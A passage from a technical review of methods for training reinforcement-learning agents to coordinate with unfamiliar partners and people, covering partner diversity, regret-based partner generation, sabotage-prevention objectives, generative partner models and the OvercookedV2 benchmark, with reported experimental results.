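1. They build better models of people. The search plays 250,000 games with various values of $\lambda$, always staying near the original clone, and a new network learns to imitate the results. A high $\lambda$ gives roughly average human play and a low one gives stronger play that still looks human. This corrects for the tendency of clones to play worse than the people they copy.
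2. They freeze the new model and train a best response to it. During this training, the learner picks the action with the highest $Q(h,a) + \lambda \log \pi_{\text{human}}(a \mid h)$, with $\lambda = 0.1$. If the clone gives one move a probability of 0.5 and another 0.001, the odd move has to be worth about 0.62 points more before the learner will choose it.
3. They run the search again during real games, this time staying near the policy from the second step. People create situations that the network never met in training, and looking a few moves ahead catches the worst mistakes.

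In a test, 56 people of widely varying skill each played one game with this agent, one with the ordinary best response to a clone, and one with a human expert who had played for more than 500 hours, without knowing which partner was which. The average scores were 17.18, 16.73 and 14.54, respectively. Both agents did better than the experts on average, but the standard errors were 1.3 to 1.5 points, so that lead is uncertain. The two agents scored about the same.

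The 14 participants who called themselves experts did best with the human experts, scoring 23.14 points, compared with 19.29 with the new agent and 16.93 with the ordinary one. Experts tend to share well-known conventions, which they can recognise in each other. The training games came from a different website, where fewer experts play.

In a second study, experts played up to 20 games, alternating between the two agents. They averaged 22.23 points with the new agent and reached the perfect score in 32 per cent of games, compared with 21.21 points and 23 per cent with the ordinary best response. Neither difference is statistically significant (p = .097 and p = .058). There were also too few games to test the three steps separately, so the study could not show which one was responsible.

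Dizdarević and colleagues used a simpler form of the same idea to build their human proxies. They continued training a clone through self-play, with the loss

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi_{\text{human}} \,\|\, \pi\right).$$

The first term is the usual reinforcement learning loss. The second grows as the policy $\pi$ gives less probability to moves that are likely under the clone. In three-player games, the original clones scored zero about 71 per cent of the time when playing with copies of themselves, usually because they lost all their lives. After the extra training, this happened in 0.27 per cent of games. The two-player proxies became 3 and 8 percentage points worse at predicting human moves, but gave hints about as often as people do. When Dizdarević and colleagues left out the second term, the resulting agents were weak, hard for people to play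 with, or both.

The method depends heavily on the clone it starts from. With only the 1,858 public games, an agent trained this way scored 12.76 with the two-player proxies, while a plain best response to a clone scored 19.41. In three-player games, where 1,221 recordings were available, the method did better than the best response, scoring 14.03 to its 11.89. Hu and colleagues say the main limitation of their version is that it needs large amounts of human data.

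## Which partners should the learner train with?

Partners in fictitious co-play differ in their random starting points and in how much training they had, while partners in a pool of clones differ according to who happened to take part. Neither method chooses partners for what they would teach the learner. Because the number of training partners is limited, later researchers have tried to choose them deliberately, usually by looking for partners whose best response is one the learner does not yet have. The most direct way of producing such partners also produced some that sabotage the task, and much of the recent work tries to eliminate them.

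### Different partners, same best response

*ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which two players each fetch one of two objects at the same time and succeed only if they fetch different ones. One possible partner always fetches the first object, and another always fetches the second. The learner has to fetch the second object with the first partner and the first object with the second partner, so it benefits from training with both.

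Suppose a third partner also always fetches the first object, by a longer route. Its path is new, but the learner's best response is still to fetch the second object. Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, call such differences superficial. They argue that a small pool should not include partners that differ only in this way.

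Several earlier methods train partners to increase a statistical measure of how much their actions or paths differ. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) gives an Overcooked example in which two pairs of cooks divide the work in the same way but walk different routes. A statistical measure treats the two conventions as entirely different, although a cook from one pair could work perfectly well with a cook from the other.

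In one test game, two players each take a series of steps to the left or right without seeing each other. Many combinations of steps lead to one goal, but only one combination leads to a second goal. A method that rewards varied actions typically filled its pool with partners that reached the first goal in different ways. A learner trained with that pool would never have met a partner heading for the second goal.

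### Measuring diversity by best responses

Rahman and colleagues' alternative, best-response diversity, trains a set of $K$ partners and a separate best response for each. Write $C_{ij}$ for the average return when partner $i$ plays with the best response trained for partner $j$. The training maximises

$$\sum_{i} C_{ii} \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j}\,(C_{ii}-C_{ij}) \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j}\,(C_{ii}-C_{ji}).$$

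The first sum is large when every partner does well with its own best response, which keeps useless partners out. The other two sums are large when each best response does badly with the other partners in the pool. If success in the two-object task is worth 1, a pool with one partner for each object scores 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. A pool of two partners who both fetch the first object scores 2 + 0 + 0 = 2, whatever routes they take.

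Rahman and colleagues tested the method in three small games, training the learner with the PLASTIC-Policy algorithm. In the first game, both players had to meet in the same corner of a grid, and in the second, they had to collect three objects together. In these two games, the learner did significantly better with unfamiliar partners than learners whose pools were made by rewarding varied behaviour or from separate training runs. Pools with higher best-response diversity also tended to produce better learners, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.80.

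In the third game, a cooking task, the learner instead scored lower than its competitors when paired with the hand-written test partners, which knew only part of the job, such as preparing the ingredients. This is probably because the first sum in the formula favours skilled partners. Fictitious co-play had gained most from including unskilled ones.

### Covering every possible partner

Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023), in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, describe more exactly what a pool should achieve. A coverage set is a set of policies that contains at least one best response to every possible partner. It is a minimum coverage set if removing any policy would leave some partner without a best response. The two-object task has infinitely many possible partners, including ones that choose at random with any probability, but either "fetch the first" or "fetch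 the second" is a best response to each of them. The ideal pool has one partner for each policy in the minimum coverage set, so that the learner has a reason to learn every policy in the set.

Best-response diversity can miss some of these members. In one of Rahman, Cui and Stone's games, the reward depends on which of four corners each player goes to.

| | Partner at A | Partner at B | Partner at C | Partner at D |
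|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner at A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Learner at B | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Learner at C | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Learner at D | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

The best response to each partner is to go to the same corner as that partner, so the minimum coverage set has four members. A pool with one partner for each corner scores 156 on the formula above. A pool with two partners at A and two at B scores 200. It scores higher because A and B pay more and are completely incompatible with each other, while C and D are partly compatible with both. Training therefore favours the pool with duplicates. A learner trained with that pool would go to A or B when its partner goes to C, and earn 6 instead of 8.

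Their remedy replaces the sums with conditions. Write $p_i$ for the partners, $b_i$ for the policies meant to be their best responses, and $J$ for the expected return of a pair. The algorithm maximises $\sum_i J(b_i, p_i)$, subject to

$$J(b_j, p_i) + \tau \le J(b_i, p_i) \quad\text{and}\quad J(b_i, p_j) + \tau \le J(b_i, p_i) \quad \text{for all } j \neq i,$$

where $\tau$ is a small positive margin. Each policy has to be better with its own partner than with any other, but it no longer matters by how much. Two partners at A break the conditions, while one partner at each corner satisfies them. During training, the program adjusts how heavily each condition counts, so the designer does not have to guess the weights.

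In the four-corner game, only this method found all four members. In a game with three members, it found all three, while best-response diversity and a related method called LIPO found two. In a foraging game, where three objects can be collected in six orders, it found four or five. The learners it produced did significantly better than their competitors in these three games and about as well in a fourth.

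These are very simple games with hand-written test partners. The method missed one or two of the six members in the foraging game, and a kitchen probably has far more. Rahman, Cui and Stone also gave the players almost no information about each other during an episode so that partners could not learn to sabotage, a problem they left for later work.

### How partners learn to sabotage

Best-response diversity, LIPO and a method called adversarial diversity all reward partners for doing badly with someone. This is a sensible way to look for new conventions, because two cooks who follow different conventions should do badly together. But there are easier ways to do badly. Sarkar and colleagues describe what can happen in Overcooked:

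1. The program trains one pair of cooks in ordinary self-play and freezes them.
2. It trains a new cook, which gains reward for scoring well with its own copy and loses reward for scoring well with a cook from the first pair.
3. At the start of a game, the new cook puts a plate in a strange place. Its own copy has learned to pick the plate up, while the older cook ignores it and goes on fetching onions.
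4. If the plate disappears, the new cook works normally. If the plate stays there, the cook ruins the game, for example by doing nothing until time runs out.

Sarkar and colleagues call the signal a handshake. It takes only a few steps, so it hardly lowers the new cook's score with its copy. The new cook's score with the older cook is terrible, so the training objective counts the new cook's behavior as a new convention, even if both cooks divide the work in the same way. A learner gains little from training with such a partner, because it gets almost no reward unless it happens to perform the right handshake, and so it can't use the reward to work out how to improve.

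Their method, CoMeDi, discourages sabotage by adding mixed-play. Up to a randomly chosen moment in each mixed-play episode, the program takes each player's actions at random from either the new convention or an older one, and it does not train on this part. After that, the new cook plays with a copy of itself and is rewarded for scoring well. A misplaced plate that nobody has picked up is then no longer a sign that the partner is an outsider, so a cook that gives up when it sees one will often lose reward.

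The conventions are trained one after another. For the $n$th, the program minimises

$$-J(\pi_n,\pi_n) \;+\; \alpha\,J(\pi_n,\pi^{*}) \;-\; \beta\,J_M(\pi_n,\pi^{*}),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the earlier convention that works best with the new one, and $J_M$ is the return from the second phase of mixed-play. With $\beta = 0$ there is no protection against sabotage.

Sarkar and colleagues show the effect of $\beta$ in a game where two players stand on a line of five spaces. Both must move at every step, and they earn reward for landing on the same space. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. The first convention the researchers trained tended to the right, so the second should ideally suit partners who tend to the left.

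| Weight on mixed-play ($\beta$) | Score with own copy (best is 2) | Games with the first convention in which a player steps off the line | Score with a left-leaning partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | 16% | 1.13 |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0% | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0% | 1.38 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0% | 1.23 |

Without mixed-play, the second convention included jumping off the line. With too much mixed-play, the second convention became more like the first, and the two played together perfectly in 24 per cent of games. Finding the right weight for mixed-play takes trial and error.

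They then tested four agents with 25 people in Coordination Ring, the kitchen where cooks collide if they go round in opposite directions. The CoMeDi agent averaged 3.68, against 2.48 for the same method without mixed-play, 2.24 for a pool that rewarded varied actions and 2.08 for self-play (all p < .001). People paired with an expert human averaged 3.25. The comparison between CoMeDi and the version without mixed-play is the most useful, because those two agents differed only in the protection against sabotage.

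The CoMeDi agent, however, learned by playing with a copy of itself while imitating the conventions in the frozen pool, rather than by playing with the pool. When Sarkar and colleagues classified the situations that arose in play with people, 20 of the 25 participants most often followed the first convention, the one from ordinary self-play. Three most often followed the eighth and two the third, but nobody kept to a single convention throughout. Knowing several conventions may have helped the agent mainly when people departed from their usual one.

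### Training against the learner's weaknesses

The methods so far build the pool first and train the learner afterwards. A partner that differs from the rest of the pool may be one that the learner could handle anyway. Wang and colleagues instead look for partners with which the current learner does worse than it could. They measure this with cooperative regret, the best achievable return with a partner minus the return the learner actually gets:

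$$\mathrm{CR}(\pi,\pi') = J(\mathrm{BR}(\pi'),\pi') - J(\pi,\pi').$$

A low score alone would be a poor reason to choose a training partner. In Forced Coordination, where neither cook can serve a soup alone, every learner scores zero with a partner that never moves. The best response also scores zero, so the regret is zero and the learner cannot improve its score with that partner.

A learner cannot always eliminate regret. In a single round of the two-object task, a learner that fetches the second object with probability $q$ has a regret of $1-q$ with the partner that fetches the first, and $q$ with the other. Its largest regret is lowest, at 0.5, when it chooses each object with equal probability. Wang and colleagues therefore aim to minimize the largest regret.

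ROTATE turns this into a contest between the learner and a program that generates partners:

1. Freeze the learner. Train a new partner, along with a best response to it, so that the learner's regret is as large as possible.
2. Add the new partner to a store of all the earlier ones.
3. Freeze the partners and train the learner with random draws from the store.
4. Go back to the first step.

Choosing partners by regret can still favor ones that sabotage the task. Wang and colleagues imagine a robot chef in a narrow kitchen that cooks well but stops for the rest of the episode if anyone comes too close. The best response to this robot is to keep away from it, which scores well, so a learner that comes too close has a large regret. But once the robot stops, no partner could achieve anything, so the learner gets no useful practice.

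Behaviour that looks like sabotage could also come from a safety rule. Sabotage is therefore defined as a property of the training objective, which is at fault if it rewards a partner for making some situations hopeless for everyone.

ROTATE's defence is to measure regret from all the states the partner visits instead of only from the start of the game. Once the robot chef has stopped, even a best response can earn nothing from there, so the regret in that state is zero. The objective also includes a bonus for competence:

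$$2\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathrm{CR}_s(\pi,\pi')\big] + \lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim X}\big[J_s(\mathrm{BR}(\pi'),\pi')\big] + \lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim B}\big[J_s(\mathrm{BR}(\pi'),\pi')\big].$$

The subscript $s$ means play starts from state $s$. Here $X$ stands for the states the partner reaches with the learner, and $B$ for the states it reaches with its best response. The first average draws equally from both. The two weights set how strongly the training favours partners that someone could work with.

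Wang and colleagues prove a minimum level of competence for any partner that maximises this objective. If the two weights add up to 2, the best achievable return from the states it visits is, on average, at least halfway between the worst return that any partner could force on the learner and the best that any partner could make possible. Because this is an average, a partner could still be hopeless in a few rare situations.

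The defence was tested in a five-round game with three actions. The players earn 1 if both choose the first action or both choose the second. If either chooses the third, they lose 1 and the game ends. In more than a third of the 341 possible situations, partners trained to maximise regret from the start of the game almost always chose the third action. ROTATE's partners almost never chose it.

In the main test, the learner played a foraging game and the five standard Overcooked kitchens with 9 to 13 unfamiliar partners per task, some trained and some written by hand. ROTATE did best on average in five of the six tasks, ahead of fictitious co-play, best-response diversity and CoMeDi. CoMeDi was the strongest competitor overall. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between mixed-play and their own objective.

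The exception was Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can work alone. The best learner there had trained with partners that simply tried to minimise its score. In that kitchen, the learner can still practise cooking alongside a hostile partner, while in Forced Coordination such a partner prevents any reward.

More helpful partners were not always better for training. In Counter Circuit, medium competence weights gave the best results with unfamiliar partners, even though higher weights gave higher scores during training. In the foraging game, higher weights improved both training scores and results with unfamiliar partners. Without the store of earlier partners, the learner did worse everywhere except in Asymmetric Advantages, probably because it forgot how to work with those partners. Wang and colleagues also tested ROTATE with human proxies, but not with people.

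### Partners from a generative model

Training each new partner from scratch takes a lot of computation. Liang and colleagues avoid this with GAMMA, which learns a single model that can imitate many partners and produce new ones. Its encoder compresses a recorded game into 16 numbers that describe a player's style, and its decoder uses those numbers and the game so far to predict the player's next action. Training rewards accurate predictions and keeps the numbers close to a standard bell-shaped distribution. To make a new partner, the program draws 16 random numbers from that distribution and gives them to the decoder. Each episode can therefore have a partner that was not in the original pool, with a style between those of several others.

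The model can learn from simulated games, human games or both. In a study with 80 people, Liang and colleagues compared training directly with partners from each source to training with a model of that source. The last section gave the study's results for single pools and clones. Each pair of figures gives the average reward without the model, then with it.

| Source of the partners | Counter Circuit | Harder version |
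|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play pool | 26.2 → 57.9 | 34.4 → 65.4 |
| CoMeDi pool | 56.9 → 72.2 | 27.1 → 34.7 |
| Pool that rewards varied actions | 76.2 → 81.1 | 64.0 → 88.3 |
| Human recordings | 53.5 → 59.7 | 85.3 → 77.5 |

The gain from 76.2 to 81.1 could easily be due to chance (p = .64), and the drop from 85.3 to 77.5 was not significant either. The other differences were significant. The learner usually learned more from training with a model of the pool than with the pool itself, although the model was trained only on games played by that pool.

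A model cannot supply every behavior missing from the partners it learned from. None of the CoMeDi partners learned to use tomatoes in the harder kitchen, so the model's partners did not use them either. Liang and colleagues explain that a cook making onion soup and a cook making tomato soup can ruin each other's dish beyond repair, and that CoMeDi avoids including both. Mixed-play probably contributes, because it starts from situations that two conventions have created together, and even a cooperative pair can earn little once the wrong ingredients are in the pot. Mixed-play, which is meant to protect against sabotage, may therefore discourage two conventions that people use.

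To make the model's partners more like people, Liang and colleagues encode a small number of human games and average the encodings. They then draw new partners from near this average instead of from the whole distribution, and retrain the decoder on the human games. The agent trained this way had the highest averages in the last section's comparison.

In an earlier round of tests with people, retraining only the decoder on a small amount of human data gave a score of 103.8 in the harder kitchen, while retraining the whole model gave 34.1. Liang and colleagues blamed the lower score on overfitting to the few human games, and later found that keeping the retrained model closer to the original largely solved the problem in simulation.

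### Searching the model for difficult partners

GAMMA draws its partners at random, so the learner may already play well with many of them. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) combines the model with a search for partners that produce high regret. Its method, GOAT, freezes the model and trains a second network, the adversary, to choose the 16 numbers. The resulting partner plays one game with a copy of itself and one with the learner. The adversary gains reward when the first score is much higher than the second, while the learner trains to raise the second score.

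Freezing the model protects against sabotage because the adversary can pick any partner the model can produce but cannot teach the model a handshake. This works only if the games the model learned from contain no sabotage. Freezing the model also does not guarantee useful partners. When Chaudhary and colleagues rewarded the adversary only for lowering the learner's score, it mostly chose partners from one small region, including one that stood still in a corner. When the reward was regret, the adversary moved from region to region as the learner improved.

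GOAT measures regret against the partner's score with its own copy, whereas Wang and colleagues use the best achievable score. In the two-object task, a partner that always fetches the first object always fails with its own copy. A learner that also fetches the first object would therefore have a measured regret of zero, although its true regret is 1. Overcooked partners can avoid this problem if they take different roles depending on where they start, but the measure may still miss partners that need a teammate unlike themselves.

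Forty people tested GOAT and five other agents in the same two kitchens. In the harder kitchen, GOAT scored 38 per cent higher than the previous best method, a significant difference. In Counter Circuit, it did not differ significantly from GAMMA (p = .35) or from the pool that rewards varied actions (p = 1.0). Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that all three were close to the highest possible score there. Liang and colleagues' results cast some doubt on this, because their human-steered agent had scored 91.1 in that kitchen, compared with 76.2 for the varied-action pool.

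The version of GAMMA in this trial learned only from simulated partners. The trial therefore shows that searching for difficult partners can work better than drawing them at random, but not whether it works better than adding a few human games.

### Partners with human limits

Unlike people, all these partners can react instantly and see everything precisely. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) instead create varied partners by giving them human limitations. In their game, the learner controls a spacecraft's main engine and its partner controls the side thrusters, so neither can land it alone.

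Each partner first learns to fly under its own set of limits, which Simmons and colleagues took from research on human perception and movement. It sees the game 80 to 110 milliseconds late on average, needs another 60 to 80 milliseconds to press a key, and then must wait 120 to 150 before its next action. The delays vary from moment to moment, with occasional long lapses. The partner also fails to notice small changes in speed and tilt. Simmons and colleagues froze 45 such partners and trained the learner with them.

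They compared the partners with 20 people, each playing alone. People pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times a second, the limited partners 1.62 times and partners without limits 6.12 times. Over 22 measures of play, the limited partners were closer to people overall than the partners without limits were, but still about 3.5 times as far from people as two random halves of the human group were from each other. The limited partners also corrected tilts too quickly, and differed less from one another than people did in how long they fired the main engine.

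The next table shows the learner's average return with new partners made by the same method as its training partners, and with partners made by the other three methods.

| The learner's training partners | New partners of the same kind | Partners of other kinds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With human-like limits | 203.4 | 266.6 | +63.1 |
| Population trained together | 277.9 | 242.9 | −34.9 |
| Fictitious co-play | 280.1 | 232.6 | −47.6 |
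| One partner that learned alongside it | 242.7 | 222.7 | −19.9 |

Only the learner trained with limited partners did better with unfamiliar kinds of partner than with the kind it trained with. This was partly because limited partners were the hardest for every learner, so any change of partner made its task easier. When Simmons and colleagues compared learners on the same unfamiliar partners, this learner did about as well as those trained with fictitious co-play or a population. Practice with slow and inconsistent partners did not make it worse with quick ones, but did not raise its score either. Simmons and colleagues have planned a study with 100 people to test whether such practice helps with human partners.

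### Which kinds of variety have helped people

The trials with people support training with partners of varied skill, using a generative model to create partners, and protecting against sabotage, though the evidence for protecting against sabotage comes from 25 people in one kitchen. Searching for difficult partners helped in one of two kitchens. Best-response diversity, minimum coverage sets, ROTATE and partners with human-like limits have so far been shown to help only when the learner is paired with programs.

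The human results do not clearly favour incompatible conventions over varied actions, although the argument about superficial differences implies that they should. CoMeDi did better than a pool with varied actions in Sarkar and colleagues' study, but worse than a different pool of that kind in both kitchens in Liang and colleagues' study. The pool that did better than CoMeDi was an extension of fictitious co-play, while the CoMeDi pool had only eight partners, each trained to play well.

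Superficial variety among partners helps, perhaps because the learner encounters more states. In theory, a best response specifies the right action in every state, but a trained network has practised only in the states it reached with its partners. For example, a partner that takes a longer route to the first object calls for the same best response as one that goes directly, but it may block the learner at a doorway where the direct partner never stood.

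## Do the benchmarks measure coordination or familiarity with the game?

An agent can do badly with a stranger even if the two would divide the work in the same way. The stranger may leave a plate in an odd place or stop in a doorway, and the agent may never have practised handling that. Researchers usually measure failure as the gap between an agent's score with its own copy and its score in cross-play, but this gap doesn't show whether the cause is a clash of conventions or a lack of practice. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue that most of the gap in Overcooked comes from poor state coverage, and that the game is therefore a bad test of zero-shot coordination.

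They began by playing with the trained agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online. In Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen, a person could stall an agent by leaving plates on several counters. The agent would stand in a corner or repeatedly pick up and put down the same onion, although it could still do every step needed to make another soup.

### The button game

Gessler and colleagues illustrate the problem with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of $N$ buttons. Button $a$ lights bulb $2a$ if the animal is a cat and bulb $2a+1$ if it is a dog. Bob sees which bulb is lit and guesses the animal. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong.

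Bob does not need to agree on anything with Alice, because an even bulb always means a cat and an odd bulb always means a dog, whichever button she prefers. Yet ten pairs of agents trained in self-play succeeded with their own partners and failed with partners from other runs. If one Alice always presses button 3, her Bob sees only bulbs 6 and 7. He never learns how to respond to bulbs 10 and 11, which an Alice who prefers button 5 would light. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner.

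The pet-guessing game that illustrated off-belief learning looks almost the same as the button game, but its light meant nothing unless the players had agreed on a code. More varied practice completely solves the button game but doesn't help with the pet-guessing game.

### Practising from other agents' situations

To find out which of these games Overcooked resembles, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents in ordinary self-play and ten more with a procedure that changes where episodes start but not who the partner is:

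1. Let every possible pairing of the ten agents play, and save every tenth situation that arises.
2. Train each agent with its own copy, starting each episode from a saved situation drawn at random.
3. Repeat both steps, ten times in all.

An agent may now start an episode with another cook blocking its way, but that cook is always a copy of the agent. Both groups trained for the same number of steps. The table gives average total rewards.

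| Layout | Ordinary: own copy | Ordinary: cross-play | Gap | Saved starts: own copy | Saved starts: cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

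Two of the five kitchens had almost no gap to begin with, so cross-play scores there can't be used to study conventions. The gap nearly disappeared in Forced Coordination and shrank by 40 and 58 per cent in the other two kitchens. At first sight, those smaller reductions seem too small to support the claim that state coverage explains most of the problem.

The gap understates the improvement, though, because the agents also got better with their own copies. In Coordination Ring, some of them found faster routines that earned about 300. Cross-play scores there rose from 96 to 198, only 16 points short of what ordinary agents had earned with their own copies. In Counter Circuit, they were 23 points short by the same comparison. No pairing failed completely any more, which is good evidence that lack of practice caused the earlier collapses.

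It is weaker evidence that conventions don't matter. In both kitchens, agents with saved starts still lost about a quarter of their score when they changed partners, perhaps because the faster routines work only with a partner that has learned them. The saved situations also came from the same ten agents that later served as test partners, so each agent had practised in situations its future partners had helped to create. Because all ten drew on one shared collection, they may have developed similar habits even though they never trained together. The procedure can help diagnose a failure, but a designer without access to the other teams' agents could not use it.

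The conclusion also concerns only partners that trained by the same method, so it does not show that Overcooked is too easy in general. Gessler and colleagues accept that the game has been a hard test for ad hoc teamwork, where partners differ much more in skill and strategy.

Conventions can also hurt coordination when agents have full visibility. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, tested four agents that start in the middle of a small grid and have to reach four different destinations. Every agent can see everything, but there are 24 ways to assign the agents to the destinations. Self-play agents scored 990 with their own copies and 77 in cross-play. Fictitious co-play raised the cross-play score only to 236.

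Kang and colleagues trained extra partners that lose reward for coming near randomly chosen situations, which forces them to find other ways of doing the task. A learner that practised partly with these partners and partly with a copy of itself scored 957 in cross-play. Like saved starts, this method lets the agent practise in situations that its own habits would never produce. In a game where everything is visible and there is time to recover, an agent that has learned what to do when another player takes its destination has learned to deal with a different convention. Conventions and state coverage are much easier to distinguish when players have to tell each other something.

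### OvercookedV2

Gessler and colleagues therefore built a version of the game in which one cook has information the other needs. Their agents see only two cells in each direction. The game picks a recipe at random, and only a cook close enough to a display can see it. The right dish earns 20 points and the wrong one loses 20. Starting positions are also random. Without any randomness, two agents could memorise a fixed sequence of moves that always works, and what they could see would not matter.

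The new kitchens pose three kinds of problem, each in a simpler and a harder layout:

- In Grounded Coordination, the cook who sees the recipe can press a button that shows it to the other cook, for a small penalty. Self-play agents avoid the penalty by inventing a code, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation there is no such button, but both cooks learn whether a delivery was correct. Suppose one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other guesses that this means onion soup. If the delivery succeeds, the pair has a code for the rest of the game. If it fails and there are only two recipes, the pair still has a code, because the onion must mean the other soup.
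- In Demo Cook there is neither a button nor feedback. The informed cook can show the recipe by starting to cook it, and the other has to take the hint.

Self-play agents scored between about 145 and 195 with their own copies. The next table gives cross-play scores.

| Layout | Self-play | Self-play with saved starts | Other-play | Fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
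| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

In the kitchens that require a code formed during play, the best method scored about one soup more than the 0 that two idle cooks would get. Fictitious co-play had the highest scores in four kitchens, but its agents did poorly even when paired with copies of themselves. Its pool also came from only 8 seeds, compared with 32 in the original study. Gessler and colleagues expected off-belief learning to find the button in Grounded Coordination and to struggle with the protocol kitchens, but they did not test it.

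Saved starts helped far less in OvercookedV2 than in the old kitchens, which is the paper's main evidence that the new game tests something else. But the comparison puts saved starts at a slight disadvantage, because agents in OvercookedV2 must remember things, such as a recipe they saw earlier, and a saved kitchen doesn't include the history that led to it. An agent that starts mid-game with an empty memory gets less useful practice than one that can see everything it needs.

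The simple Demo Cook kitchen is an exception. Saved starts cut the gap there from 138 to 54, so lack of practice was evidently a large part of the difficulty. This is also the only OvercookedV2 kitchen in which Benintendi and colleagues tested MATE. Their other-play agents scored about 70 points more there than the ones in the table. That difference, which comes from how the two teams set up the same method, is several times larger than MATE's lead over other-play. MATE's result in this kitchen is weak evidence that it would help in the kitchens where nobody can demonstrate the recipe.

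### Changing the kitchen instead of the partner

If agents fail mainly because they have practised in too few situations, a designer could vary the task instead of the partner. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained agents purely in self-play but gave them a different environment in every episode.

They first tried this on a small open grid, where two agents earn a reward for standing on two different green cells. If the grid never changes, each self-play pair settles on a rule such as "red goes up, blue goes down". When the starting points and green cells move around, no fixed route works, and the agents have to respond to what they see. With unfamiliar partners on a grid they had never seen, these agents scored 0.931. An agent that responded perfectly would score 0.955.

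This worked less well when Jha and colleagues added a second pair of rewarded cells, which raised the number of good plans from two to four. The score fell to 0.40, which was still better than fictitious co-play at 0.25 and ordinary self-play at 0.08, even though both of those had trained on the grid used in the test.

For Overcooked, they wrote a program that takes the walls of a standard kitchen and places pots, plates, onions and serving areas at random. It can make about $10^{17}$ kitchens, and they kept the five standard ones out of training. In cross-play across those five, their agents still beat agents that had trained in them. Their agents also beat the specialists in 100 newly generated kitchens, where fictitious co-play and E3T both scored zero. E3T is a strong method that makes the training partner act partly at random and teaches the learner to predict that partner's actions.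 An agent that scores well in one kitchen and zero in a slightly different one has learned a route through the first kitchen rather than the general task of cooking and serving onions.

Eighty people then played in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Teams with the varied-kitchen agent outscored teams with fictitious co-play (p < .001) but scored lower than teams with E3T, which had trained in the test kitchen. But people rated the varied-kitchen agent the least frustrating and the best at adapting to them, and it bumped into them least often. A version with some extra training in the test kitchen got significantly better ratings than E3T (p < .01). Jha and colleagues think the agent gives way to people even when this means fewer soups for the team, so a ranking by score alone would not reflect what people liked about it.

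They conclude that agents trained in varied kitchens learn general norms of cooperation, such as keeping out of the way. State coverage could explain the results equally well, since an agent trained in an enormous number of kitchens has met a copy of itself in almost every awkward position. Their experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

They also tried varying the partner and the kitchen together by adding E3T's partly random partners. The average cross-play score in the standard kitchens dropped from 130.5 to 28.2. They suspected the combination was too noisy for a network of that size and would need longer training.

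### Varying both

Zhang and colleagues got the combination to work in November 2026 with a method called Cross Environment Co-Play. The first stage trains several agents separately in self-play, each across many generated kitchens, and saves early, middle and late versions of each. In the second stage, a new learner trains across many kitchens with a frozen partner pool of six agents and their earlier versions.

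The learner also has to predict the next state of the game. From the contents of its recurrent memory, $z_t$, and its own action $a_t$, a second network predicts the next state $s_{t+1}$, and training reduces

$$L_{\text{pred}} = -\log p(s_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t).$$

The next state depends on what the partner does, so the learner can predict it well only if $z_t$ contains information about the partner as well as the kitchen. Without this extra prediction task, cross-play scores were clearly lower throughout training.

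A foraging game shows why training in varied environments alone may not prepare agents for new partners. Two agents earn a reward only if both go to the same one of two goals and stay there. Agents trained in self-play with changing goal positions did well with new positions, but their scores dropped when the partner was new. When the positions and the partner were both new, they earned about half as much as the agent from Cross Environment Co-Play. This is probably because a convention such as "go to the higher goal" works wherever the goals are, as long as the partner follows it too, so training with moving goals doesn't discourage it.

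Zhang and colleagues found such differences in Overcooked too. In one corner of Coordination Ring, some agents in their pool set off clockwise with an onion and others anticlockwise, even though all had trained across many kitchens. However, the pool as a whole was not unusually varied. It scored 0.30 on a measure of how much partners' actions differ in the same situation, compared with 0.31 for a fictitious co-play pool and 0.43 for CoMeDi. Greater variety of this kind therefore does not explain the method's advantage.

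In the trial with 73 people, each person was assigned Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit and played one game with each of six agents. Teams with the new agent scored significantly more than teams with any of the others, including the agent that had trained in varied kitchens without varied partners. People also rated the new agent more adaptable, less frustrating and less often in their way. The new agent had never trained in either kitchen, while four of the other five agents had.

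The new method's trial did not include E3T, GAMMA or GOAT, although E3T had outscored varied-kitchen training in the 2025 trial with people. The new method also needs far more training than varied kitchens alone, because each of its partners trains for as many steps as the final agent. Its trial therefore supports adding partners and prediction to varied kitchens, but does not show that this is the best use of the extra computation.

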